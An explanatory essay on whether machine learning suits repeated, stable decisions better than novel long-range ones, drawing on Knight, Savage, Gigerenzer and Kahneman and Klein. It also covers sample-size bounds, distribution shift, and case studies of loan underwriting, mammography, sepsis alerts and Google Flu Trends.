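# Is AI better suited to routine, repeated environments than to long-range planning decisions?

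## The claim, who makes it, and the separate questions inside it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which people fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Nearly everything now sold as AI uses it, from spam filters to chatbots. A common claim is that it works well where similar cases recur under steady conditions, and poorly on novel choices whose results lie far in the future. Economists, psychologists and military scholars have argued for versions of this claim, drawing on ideas about risk and planning that are decades older than the technology.

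Two decisions illustrate the claim. A bank receives thousands of applications for personal loans. The applicants resemble earlier ones and fill in the same form, and within a few years the bank knows which of them repaid. A manufacturer, meanwhile, is deciding whether to build a factory for a kind of product that nobody sells yet. It has no earlier entrants to learn from, its customers can't say what they would pay, its competitors have yet to appear, and ten years may pass before anyone can tell whether the factory was a good idea. Computers already make a large share of loan decisions, while boards of directors still make the decisions about new markets. The factory decision is hard for several reasons, and whether this division reflects a limit of the technology or just habit depends on what those reasons are.

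### How a model learns from past cases

A *model* is a program that gets its behaviour from data, through a process called *training*. Say the bank has records of 100,000 old loans, each showing the borrower's income, debts and payment history, and whether the borrower defaulted. Training begins with a formula whose numerical weights are more or less arbitrary. A computer runs the records through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from what happened, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats. The bank can then use the trained formula to estimate the chance of default for a new application.

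That estimate is a prediction in the statistical sense. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) define prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, so the word covers recognising a face in a photograph as well as guessing next year's sales.

The bank's formula is useful only if new applicants resemble the old ones in the relevant ways. Statisticians describe this using a *distribution*, the pattern of probabilities from which cases come. Here, that means how common each sort of applicant is and how often each sort defaults. An environment is *stable* if the distribution and the rules stay the same over time, and *changing* if they don't. If a recession doubles the default rate among builders, the distribution no longer matches the one behind the model's training data, a mismatch researchers call *distribution shift*. If the bank starts lending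 sums ten times larger than any in its records, it is relying on *extrapolation*, meaning prediction for inputs outside the range of the training data.

Chatbots run on *language models*, which developers train on huge amounts of text and now usually also by trial and error on tasks. An *agent* is a model that takes an action, receives the result and continues, using tools and memory provided by surrounding software (its *harness*). Language models make it less clear what counts as a past case. No records exist for the manufacturer's new product, but a language model's training text includes thousands of accounts of other firms entering other markets.

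The factory is an example of a *strategic decision*, a costly, hard-to-reverse commitment made under uncertainty, with results that arrive late. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes such decisions as high-stakes, unstructured and novel, with many interacting parts and delayed, noisy feedback. That description contains four or five separate difficulties.

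### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

The oldest idea behind the claim comes from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used *risk* for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He used *uncertainty* for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group.

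In Knight's account, grouping many cases makes the overall result more predictable. A lender who can't tell whether one borrower will default can still know fairly closely how many in ten thousand will, and can set the interest rate to cover the loss. Knight explained production for a general market in the same way. A consumer often can't say what he will want next year, or how badly, but a producer who sells to many people can forecast their total demand quite well. The manufacturer with one factory has nothing to average over. It also faces both of the unknowns that Knight attributed to the time production takes: what the operation will yield, and what people will want once the goods are ready.

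Knight qualified the distinction in two ways that bear on AI. First, he allowed that uniqueness does not matter where someone can calculate a real probability. If a gambler knows the odds, the laws of probability still hold even when every wager is in a different game. Knight thought such calculations were seldom possible in business. Second, he noticed that one can group decisions by the person who makes them. One person's judgments on a hundred different matters form a class, with some tendency towards a steady success rate, although he thought this worked only "within narrow limits". By that reasoning, a human or machine forecaster could have a measurable record on questions that never repeat.

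The statistician Leonard Savage drew a different line in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory a rational person lists every possible state of the world *s*, gives each a probability *p(s)*, gives each consequence a value *u*, and picks the action *a* with the highest expected value:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s), summed over all states s.

The sum requires a complete list of states. Savage accepted that such lists exist only in what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts that he explained this limit with two proverbs, saying that one can always look before one leaps in a small world, but that in a large world there are some bridges one cannot cross before coming to them.

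His examples of activities beyond the theory were planning a picnic and playing chess, which are beyond it for different reasons. The rules of chess are complete and public, so the states could in principle be listed, but the list would include something like 10^120 possible games, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Nobody can list all the states for a picnic, even in principle, because something may happen that no guest thought of.

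These two examples differ greatly for machine learning. A chess program can do without the full list if it has a good estimate of which positions favour it, and it can play as many practice games as its owners will pay for, under the same rules as in competition. A picnic simulator can't include surprises that its author didn't imagine. So Savage's border, taken literally, puts chess on the wrong side for judging what AI can do.

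### Gigerenzer's stable and unstable situations

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has applied these ideas to AI most directly. In an interview about his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, he distinguishes stable situations, in which tomorrow is likely to resemble today, from ill-defined and unstable ones. He argues that AI succeeds in chess, Go and industrial routines. He sees no evidence that deep learning, the training of large layered networks, does better under uncertainty than *heuristics*, simple rules that deliberately ignore most of the information. In *Heuristics*, Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) had already assigned statistics to problems with known options and estimable probabilities, and heuristics to problems without these features. They pointed to the risk calculations of large banks, which "missed every crisis and prevented none".

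The reasoning is statistical. A complex model has to estimate many quantities from past data. Each estimate brings some error, and if conditions then change, the estimates are out of date. Harry Markowitz won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for a method of choosing investments that needs the expected return and variance of every asset and the covariance of every pair, which makes 1,325 estimates for 50 assets. Gigerenzer recounts that when Markowitz invested for his own retirement, he split the money equally, which requires no estimates.

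Gigerenzer's other main example is Google's attempt to track influenza from people's searches between 2007 and 2015. Engineers went through some 50 million search terms and 450 million candidate algorithms and settled on a formula with 45 terms. It missed the swine flu outbreak of summer 2009 because flu was a winter illness in the historical data. Gigerenzer and his colleagues later tried a simple rule that used the latest available count of flu-related doctor visits as the forecast for the following week. Over the eight years, this rule did much better than Google's formula.

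These are good examples of simple models beating elaborate ones. They are weaker evidence about AI and people, since neither comparison tested human judgment, and a computer can split money equally or copy last week's figure as easily as a person can. Gigerenzer's practical advice, to keep away from current AI in uncertain situations and solve the problem oneself, goes beyond what these examples show. The elaborate models did worse because conditions changed. Flu counts and share prices also come in long series, with a new result every week or day, so the examples provide little evidence about one-off choices or results that take a decade.

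Gigerenzer also expects that cars will drive themselves only in restricted areas, and he thinks these cars will push people to make streets more regular and drivers more predictable. This complicates his own division, because people sometimes make an environment stable so that the machine can work in it.

### When experience teaches, and when it misleads

Psychologists reached the same distinction by studying human judgment. Daniel Kahneman had documented errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuition serves them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that a person's intuition deserves trust when the environment contains reliable cues, which they call high validity, and the person has had long practice with quick and unequivocal feedback. Experienced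 fire commanders and neonatal nurses meet these conditions, but stock pickers and experts who make long-range political forecasts do not. In Philip Tetlock's study, such forecasters did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

The conditions are close to what a model needs in training. Long-range decisions give both models and human strategists too little to learn from, since a strategist may meet only a handful of cases in a career and learn years later how each one turned out. AI may well do badly at these decisions, but judging whether it is unsuited to them means comparing it with people, whose record is also poor in several of these fields.

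Kahneman and Klein also asked when a formula beats an expert, and their answer only partly fits the common claim. They cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies that compared mechanical prediction with professional judgment, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the professionals were better in 8. Kahneman and Klein argue that algorithms have an advantage in very predictable settings, such as automatic trains at airports, where people's attention lapses, and in settings with weak cues, where people are inconsistent. In one experiment they describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality-test profiles, built a simple statistical imitation of each clinician, and tried both on new cases. The imitations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on,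 because they applied the same weights every time.

Personal loan decisions rely on weak cues, since few borrowers default and little in an application reveals which ones will. Algorithms still replaced loan officers, and Kahneman and Klein list the gains as fairer judgments, faster decisions and lower costs. This was possible more because lending decisions are repeated than because defaults are predictable.

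They do set strict conditions for using an algorithm. Its builders need confidence in their list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the expense, and a low chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. The factory decision fails at least three of these. But the conditions suit the algorithms of 2009, which were mostly formulas built for one purpose from variables that people had chosen. Nobody draws up a list of variables for a language model, and it is an open question whether a language model needs a body of closely similar cases, as those algorithms did.

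Robin Hogarth, a psychologist whose work Kahneman and Klein use, showed that plenty of experience with quick feedback can still teach the wrong lesson. He called a learning environment *kind* when feedback is plentiful and accurate, and *wicked* when it is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made this more exact by comparing the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they apply the lesson. If the two match, apart from random noise, the environment is kind. In their running example, a manager hires only people who score above 10 on a test, and so never finds out how the others would have done. The local university may also quietly lower its standards, so that the best candidates stop applying. Or the new hires may do well because they get excellent mentors, and the manager credits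 the test. A bank has the first problem with its loans, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The most extreme case is a physician in a New York hospital in the early 20th century who was known for spotting typhoid before anyone else. He examined patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he predicted. He had many similar cases and prompt feedback, but because his forecasts kept coming true, more patients would only have made him more confident. Hogarth and colleagues also note that change alone need not make an environment wicked, since anyone can learn the cycle of the seasons from experience.

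### Prediction and judgment

The standard statement of the claim for military decisions is *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheap, which raises the value of good data and clear judgment, and that both are often lacking in war. By judgment they mean deciding what outcomes are worth. In their popular summary, The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, they give the example of a machine that may forecast rain, while a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

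In their 2020 paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay sorted military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is. They expect automation in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Strategy and command have sparse data and contested goals, so they leave those to people. Where goals are clear but data are poor, as in some targeting, they warn that a machine will act confidently on a bad prediction. Intelligence analysis has plentiful data but requires difficult judgment, so they recommend that people and machines share it. They add that if one side's AI becomes good at solving a problem, a savvy adversary will try to change the problem, which has no counterpart in the loan office.

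This argument contains two different obstacles, sparse data and difficult judgment. Sparse data limits what a machine can predict, and better data or better learning methods could ease it. Difficult judgment concerns whose values should govern. A government might refuse to let a machine choose its war aims even if the machine predicted the result of every option perfectly, and that refusal would not show how well the machine plans. The National Interest article's conclusion that "strategy and leadership cannot be automated" rests mostly on judgment, so a test of skill could hardly confirm or refute it. Experts also disagree about how learnable war is. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as an uncertain activity in which the best moves still reliably improve the odds.

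The belief that people have an edge over AI remains common. An article in War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes how people present intuition as an inherent advantage over AI and as a reason to keep lethal decisions in human hands. In business research, the claim has become something like a premise. In *AI as Strategist*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Joshua Gans (2025) builds a mathematical model of a firm whose strategist is an AI. He presumes that AI has the advantage in structured, data-rich settings and people in novel or ambiguous ones. One result he derives is that an AI needs less formal authority in data-rich areas because staff will tend to agree with it there. But he calls his picture of AI "a caricature" and the paper a thought experiment, and he doesn't test the presumption, so the paper isn't evidence for the claim.

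Csaszar and colleagues found in a test that investors were at least as interested in business plans written by GPT-3.5, an early language model, as in plans from entrepreneurs admitted to a startup accelerator. Investors show interest long before a firm succeeds or fails, so the result doesn't settle whether AI is suited to long-range planning. Csaszar and colleagues also note Felin and Holweg's concern that a model trained on past text will repeat conventional strategies.

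### Six dimensions that come apart

Together, these writers describe at least six properties of a decision: the number of comparable past cases, how stable conditions are, how new the case is, the number of dependent steps, the feedback delay (the time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was good), and the decision's effect on its own surroundings. Decisions about loans and new factories differ on nearly all six, which makes the contrast persuasive but does little to explain which properties matter. Chess and spam filtering combine the properties in other ways.

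| | Personal loans | Spam filtering | Chess | Entering a new market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable cases | Many | Very many | Very many, through practice games | Few or none |
| Stability | Fair, until the economy turns | Low: senders adapt | Complete: fixed rules | Low |
| Novelty of each case | Low | Mixed | New positions, familiar rules | High |
| Dependent steps | One | One | Dozens of moves | Many |
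| Feedback delay | Months to years | Minutes to days | The length of a game | Years |
| Effect on surroundings | Some | Strong | None on the rules | Strong |

Machines play chess well even though it demands long planning. A move can look harmless and lose the game thirty moves later, and strong players reach positions that nobody has seen before. Long chains of dependent steps are therefore not enough to make a task too hard for machines. But the rules of chess never change, and every game ends with a clear result. Spam filtering is routine, one small decision repeated billions of times, but its conditions keep changing. When a filter learns to block a phrase, senders stop using that phrase, so the people who run the filter have to keep retraining it. The senders are a small-scale example of Goldfarb and Lindsay's savvy adversary.

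The word *horizon* is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean a number of steps or a length of time. A chess game takes many steps but little time, while approving a thirty-year mortgage is a single step whose final outcome may not be known for three decades. Mortgages are also repeated and similar, so a lender can have many cases to learn from even though feedback comes late. The delay harms learning indirectly, because loans old enough to have run their full term reflect the borrowers and house prices of a generation ago. Knight made this point in 1921, when he wrote that learning takes time and that the situation changes in the meantime.

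A task can also be new and still give quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural steel has lost its heat shielding. The fire is unlike any they have trained for, but they will find out within minutes whether they read it correctly. Proving a new mathematical theorem may take hundreds of dependent steps that nobody has taken before, yet a computer can check the finished formal proof almost at once. Researchers call a task whose result people can test quickly and reliably a *checkable task*. A model can practise such tasks on problems that are new to everyone without waiting years to find out whether it was right.

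## Why many similar cases under stable conditions can be learned

The bank with 100,000 old loans has to predict how new loans will turn out. To learn this from the old ones, it needs an assumption, usually that past and future cases are *independent* draws from the same distribution. Independence means that one borrower's default doesn't make anyone else's more likely, and the same distribution means that conditions stay stable. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) write that without any such assumption "we would be dead in the water".

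Under this assumption, the bank's problem resembles estimating the share of red marbles in a huge jar from a handful. An estimate from a small handful can easily be wrong, but large errors become rare as the handful grows, and mathematicians can calculate how rare.

Independence is the easier of the two conditions to overlook. Suppose the bank lent to a thousand employees of one factory. If the factory closes, most of them default together, so the bank learns little more from those thousand loans than from one. Ordinary loans are less closely linked, but a recession still hits many borrowers at once, so a real bank needs more cases than the calculations below suggest.

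### How many cases are enough

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that links the size of a sample to its reliability. Let p be the true default rate and p̂ the rate among n independent loans. Then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ne²)

where e is the error the bank is willing to allow. If d is the chance it will accept of exceeding that error, setting the right-hand side equal to d and solving for n gives

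n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(2/d) is about 3.69. To know its default rate to within 5 percentage points, the bank needs 3.69/0.005, or 738 loans. For a company that has made 8 acquisitions, solving the same formula for e gives about 0.48, so if four of the eight succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every possible rate. An exact calculation narrows the range to roughly 16% to 84%, which is still too wide to show whether the company is good at acquisitions or should stop making them.

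Because the formula divides by e squared, halving the error takes four times as many cases, and getting within one percentage point takes 18,445. At one acquisition a year, the company would need about seven centuries to match the bank's 738 cases, and the economy would change in that time.

### From a rate to a formula

Besides the default rate, which is a single number, the bank wants a formula that separates good applicants from bad ones. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a formula only if the bank chose it before looking at the data. Training fits the formula to the old loans, so it will perform well on them whether or not it reflects a real pattern. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a student who memorises the answers to past exams and can't answer new questions.

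The simplest remedy is to keep some loans out of training and test the finished formula on them. The inequality then applies again, so about 738 fresh loans are enough to measure the formula's error rate to within 5 points, however complicated the formula is. But this guarantee weakens each time analysts reuse the test loans. If they try twenty formulas, each with a 5% chance of a misleading score, they can expect about one misleading score, and it may well belong to the formula they pick.

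A small change to the inequality allows for this. The chance that at least one of k formulas gets a misleading score is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so the requirement becomes

n ≥ ln(2k/d) / (2e²).

Because n grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate formulas, testing a million formulas instead of one raises it only from 738 to 3,501. A bank with 100,000 loans can therefore have a computer search all million and still trust the best formula's score to within 5 points. For the company with eight acquisitions, comparing just two rules of thumb raises the possible error above 50 points.

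Most formulas have weights that can take any value, which makes k infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis therefore measured how flexible a family of formulas is instead of counting the formulas. Their measure, the *VC dimension*, is the largest number of cases for which the family can reproduce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. A straight line can split three suitably placed points on a page in every possible way, but it can't do this for four points, however they are placed. A credit score that adds up 20 weighted inputs has a VC dimension of 21. The possible gap between the error on old cases and the error on new ones shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of d/n, where d is the VC dimension.

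Large neural networks do far better than this theory suggests. They are flexible enough to fit randomly assigned answers. Zhang and colleagues note that a guarantee for them might take trillions of examples, whereas thousands are often enough in practice. Larger networks often do better on new cases than smaller ones, although their VC dimension is higher.

The bounds are correct, but they describe the worst case because they have to hold for every formula a network could express and every distribution that could have produced the data. In practice, training usually starts from small weights, adjusts them gradually and tends to settle on fairly simple patterns, which real data often contain. Researchers can't yet fully explain this, so developers mostly rely on tests with fresh cases. The sample sizes above are enough for a guarantee, but a model may learn from fewer examples. Repetition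 still helps a great deal when a network is trained from scratch. On many tasks, according to Zhang and colleagues, deep learning overtakes simple linear formulas only with many thousands of examples.

### Formulas against experts

People can learn from the same cases, and none of this mathematics compares them with machines. Psychologists began comparing the two long before modern AI. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) collected about twenty studies that compared statistical formulas with trained professionals at predicting outcomes such as who would succeed in a course or break parole. The formulas were nearly always at least as accurate as the professionals.

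Grove and Meehl later distinguished the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the information over, perhaps with colleagues, while in mechanical prediction a fixed procedure such as an equation combines it. The methods differ only in how they combine information, so a mechanical rule can use an interviewer's ratings as inputs.

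The largest of these comparisons is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cited. It pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula clearly won in as few as 33% of studies, and clinicians clearly won in as many as 16%. The pattern held across types of judge and levels of experience. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material, though many people would expect human judgment to help most with interviews.

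This advantage is modest because ties were common, although a formula that ties with an expert is usually much cheaper. The studies also cover only the half of the common claim that concerns routine, repeated decisions. Researchers need many cases with known outcomes to score a method, and they lack these for nearly all the decisions a board of directors would call strategic.

In a newer experiment on the loan decision itself, *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied 140,000 car loan applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human or algorithmic underwriting. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower incidence of default. People and the algorithm performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex loans human performance fell while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. If AI suited only the most routine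 cases, its advantage should have been largest on the simple loans. Part of the gap may reflect employees' motives rather than their skill, however, since *Rise of the Machines* also links it to decisions where an employee's interests are likely to conflict with the lender's.

In medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion* identifies breast screening and colonoscopy as the perceptual tasks with the strongest evidence of benefit from AI. Breast screening is highly repetitive, since radiologists read hundreds of scans a week and most show no cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. Screening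 with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the system cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, and many Swedish regions have started to introduce it.

MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI support, so it can't show how the software would do alone. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany's screening programme. The radiologists chose when to use the software, which makes this weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but after statistical adjustment the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. In the AI group, 204 women were diagnosed with cancer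 after the software prompted a radiologist to reconsider a scan they had read as clear. Doctors also found 20 cancers among the scans that the software had tagged as normal.

### What the theory leaves open

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees nothing once the distribution changes, but that doesn't mean learning must fail. Zhang and colleagues point out that some models happen to keep working after a change, and that developers can sometimes detect and correct for a change if they can assume something about its form.

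They also imagine everyone swapping the words "cat" and "dog" overnight while the photographs stay the same. No learner, human or machine, could discover the swap from the photographs. Experiments are needed to show how much damage more ordinary changes do.

Under the *no-free-lunch theorem*, no method can predict unseen cases better than chance if all possible patterns are equally likely, even when conditions are stable. Suppose a loan form has three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight kinds of applicant, and the bank has seen five of them. Each of the other three kinds may repay or default, which leaves eight possible patterns. If all eight are equally likely, any prediction about an unseen kind is right in four patterns and wrong in the other four, which is no better than a coin flip. In the general version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), every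 algorithm has an expected error of (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of possible answers. That is one half for a yes-or-no question and nine tenths for a choice among ten.

The theorem applies to any procedure that turns past cases into predictions, including a loan officer's intuition, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to build only specialised systems. If every pattern were equally likely, thirty years of experience would not help the officer with a kind of applicant she had never seen. She does better than chance because similar people tend to behave similarly, and she expects them to. The theorem therefore can't show that humans handle new cases better than machines do. Humans would have an advantage only if their expectations fit the world better than the machine's.

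The theorem's premise is also very unrealistic. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program, but such strings are rare. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten binary digits. A problem picked with equal probability from all possible problems is therefore almost always noise, which nobody could learn.

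Real data usually contain regularities. For instance, borrowers with heavy debts are more likely to default in one town after another. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains, a preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data have a simple structure. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, a formal measure of simplicity, for all data, so practical methods can only approximate this preference. How much the no free lunch theorem matters in practice depends on how well a learner's built-in preferences match the problems it meets.

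### Borrowing experience from other tasks

Data about other cases can also provide useful expectations. Suppose the company with eight acquisitions gets records from many similar companies, whose success rates average 30% and mostly fall between 10% and 50%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining earlier knowledge with new evidence, those records can count as roughly 20 extra acquisitions, 6 of them successful. Adding the company's own 4 successes in 8 gives 10 successes in 28, or 36%. The margin of error is about 18 percentage points, compared with 34 for the eight cases alone, even using the exact calculation.

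The company has made no new acquisitions. It is relying on the assumption that it resembles the other companies instead of on repeated experience of its own. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate will look more precise than it is.

Neural networks can borrow in a similar way, though less explicitly, through what researchers call *transfer*. Developers of medical-image models often start with a network trained on everyday photographs. Its weights already pick out edges and textures, so it needs fewer scans to learn what a tumour looks like.

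Language models extend transfer to almost any subject people write about. Training adjusts a model's weights to predict the next word in merger announcements, court judgments, chemistry papers and many other kinds of text. A model that captures some of how companies, judges and molecules behave will predict those words better. A user can describe an unfamiliar task in a few sentences, perhaps with two or three examples, and the model can often attempt it without further training. The business plans that Csaszar and colleagues tested came from a general-purpose model of this kind.

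The number of times a company has faced a decision is therefore a poor measure of the evidence available to a language model. Human strategists also draw on history, case studies and earlier jobs. They have read much less than the model was trained on, but they may know things about their own company that nobody has written down. The training text also has gaps, because people write more about famous successes than about ventures that quietly closed. A lesson from one industry may also be wrong in another.

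Transfer lets a model learn from fewer cases, but people still need just as many to check it. Measuring a success rate to within 5 points with Hoeffding's guarantee takes 738 independent results, and no company will get that many from its own acquisitions. Researchers can instead follow Knight's reasoning and score one model on hundreds of unrelated questions. This gives a trustworthy success rate for that mixture of questions, though the model's rate on acquisitions alone could be quite different.

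## What happens when conditions drift away from the training data

A bank can trust a formula it has tested on enough fresh loans, as long as the next loans come from the same distribution. The distribution is rarely exactly the same, because borrowers, patients and prices change while a model is in use, and people often build a model in one place and run it in another. The difference can be harmless or make the model worthless, depending mainly on which part of the distribution has changed.

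### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a hospital uses a model to score its patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The inputs x are readings such as temperature, heart rate and blood tests, and the outcome y is whether the patient develops sepsis. Their joint distribution splits up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Here P(y | x) is the chance that a patient with given readings has sepsis, and P(x | y) is how common those readings are among patients who have sepsis, or among those who don't.

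In *covariate shift*, the inputs P(x) change but P(y | x) stays the same. Say a nursing home opens nearby and the hospital starts to see many more people in their nineties. Any given set of readings still carries the same risk, so a perfect formula would need no correction. The trained formula has seen few patients of that age, however, and its rough estimates for them now matter more. (If it had seen none, it would have to extrapolate, which is a harder problem.)

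In *label shift*, an outcome such as sepsis becomes more or less common, but the patients who have it look the same as before. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found sepsis rates between 2.2% and 7.1% at four US health systems. If a set of readings is nine times as common among septic patients as among others, then by Bayes' rule a patient with those readings has a 17% risk of sepsis where the overall rate is 2.2%, and a 41% risk where it is 7.1%. A model trained where the rate is 2.2% would still rank patients correctly where it is 7.1%, but it would understate their risk. Multiplying each patient's predicted odds by about 3.4 would correct this, and the hospital needs only its new overall rate to calculate that number.

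In *concept shift*, the relation P(y | x) changes. Fever and fast breathing, for example, had often been signs of a bacterial infection, but when COVID-19 arrived they could also mean a new virus. A hospital can spot covariate shift from patients' charts alone, but concept shift may leave the charts looking the same, so detecting it requires finding out what happened to the patients.

Real events tend to mix different kinds of drift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model around each health system's first COVID-19 case. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before that case and 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so they had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker on average. But losing healthy patients could only have raised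 the share to about 14%, and the number of alerts also rose, from 953 a day to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been false alarms or correct warnings about very sick people.

### A limit on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a yes-or-no formula can do when conditions change. Let e_old be its error rate in the old conditions and e_new its error rate in the new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, every formula in a given family satisfies

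e_new ≤ e_old + ½D + 4·√((2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ.

The distance D measures how different the old and new inputs are, based on how often formulas in this family disagree with each other. For any two formulas, we can compare the share of patients they disagree about at the old hospital with the share at the new one. The largest difference between those shares, across all pairs in the family, is ½D. This matters because two formulas may agree on nearly all the old patients but disagree on many of the new ones, and then we can't tell from the old data which one to use.

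The square-root term allows for error in estimating D from a sample, where m is the number of patients sampled from each hospital and v is the family's VC dimension. λ is the smallest sum of error rates at the two hospitals that any single formula in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no formula in the family works well at both hospitals, and training on the old data alone can't be expected to produce one that works at the new hospital.

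The hospital can estimate D without knowing any patient outcomes. It can mix old and new records, train a second model to tell them apart, and see how often that model is right. For a slightly simpler version of D, ½D is 0 if the second model does no better than a coin flip, 0.2 if it is right 60% of the time, and 1 if it is always right. If the sepsis score has an error rate of 5% at the old hospital, λ is 3%, and the second model is right 60% of the time, the score's error rate at the new hospital could be as high as 28%, before the allowance for sampling.

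For a score with 20 weighted inputs, that allowance is still 29 percentage points with records of 100,000 patients from each hospital. Reducing it to one point would take records of about 130 million patients from each. Like the VC bounds, the theorem covers the worst case, and it is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a forecast.

The most important item on the list is λ, because it depends on outcomes at the new hospital and can't be determined from patient charts, however many there are. In the overnight swap of "cat" and "dog", D is zero but λ is 1, so the theorem allows an error rate of 100%.

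### Sepsis alerts, flu searches and house prices

The model behind the alerts in 2020 came from Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured its *AUC*, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model flagged nearly one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The model caught just 33% of sepsis cases, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

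Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave an explanation other than distribution shift for the gap between the two AUC figures. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. The two figures therefore measure different things, and the gap could have appeared in a hospital where nothing had changed. Wong and colleagues also suspect the model's use of antibiotics as an input, since an order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already thinks the patient may have an infection.

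Shift between hospitals may still be part of the reason the model's performance varies. External tests of the same sepsis model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in method.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital visits, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so the improvement can't all be attributed to local tuning. Even after tuning, catching 60% of cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one hospital and 37 at another, and between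 74% and 87% of flagged patients didn't have sepsis. Among the cases the model caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

Google Flu Trends is a stronger case for shift. After it missed the swine flu of 2009, engineers updated the formula, and it began to overestimate flu instead. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 its figure was more than double the official one. One winter's panic can't explain two years of overestimates, though the usual explanation was that alarming news reports had made healthy people search for flu. Google's search engine had also changed. In 2011 it started suggesting additional search terms, and in early 2012 it started returning possible diagnoses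 to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have produced more flu searches from the same number of sick people, which would be concept shift.

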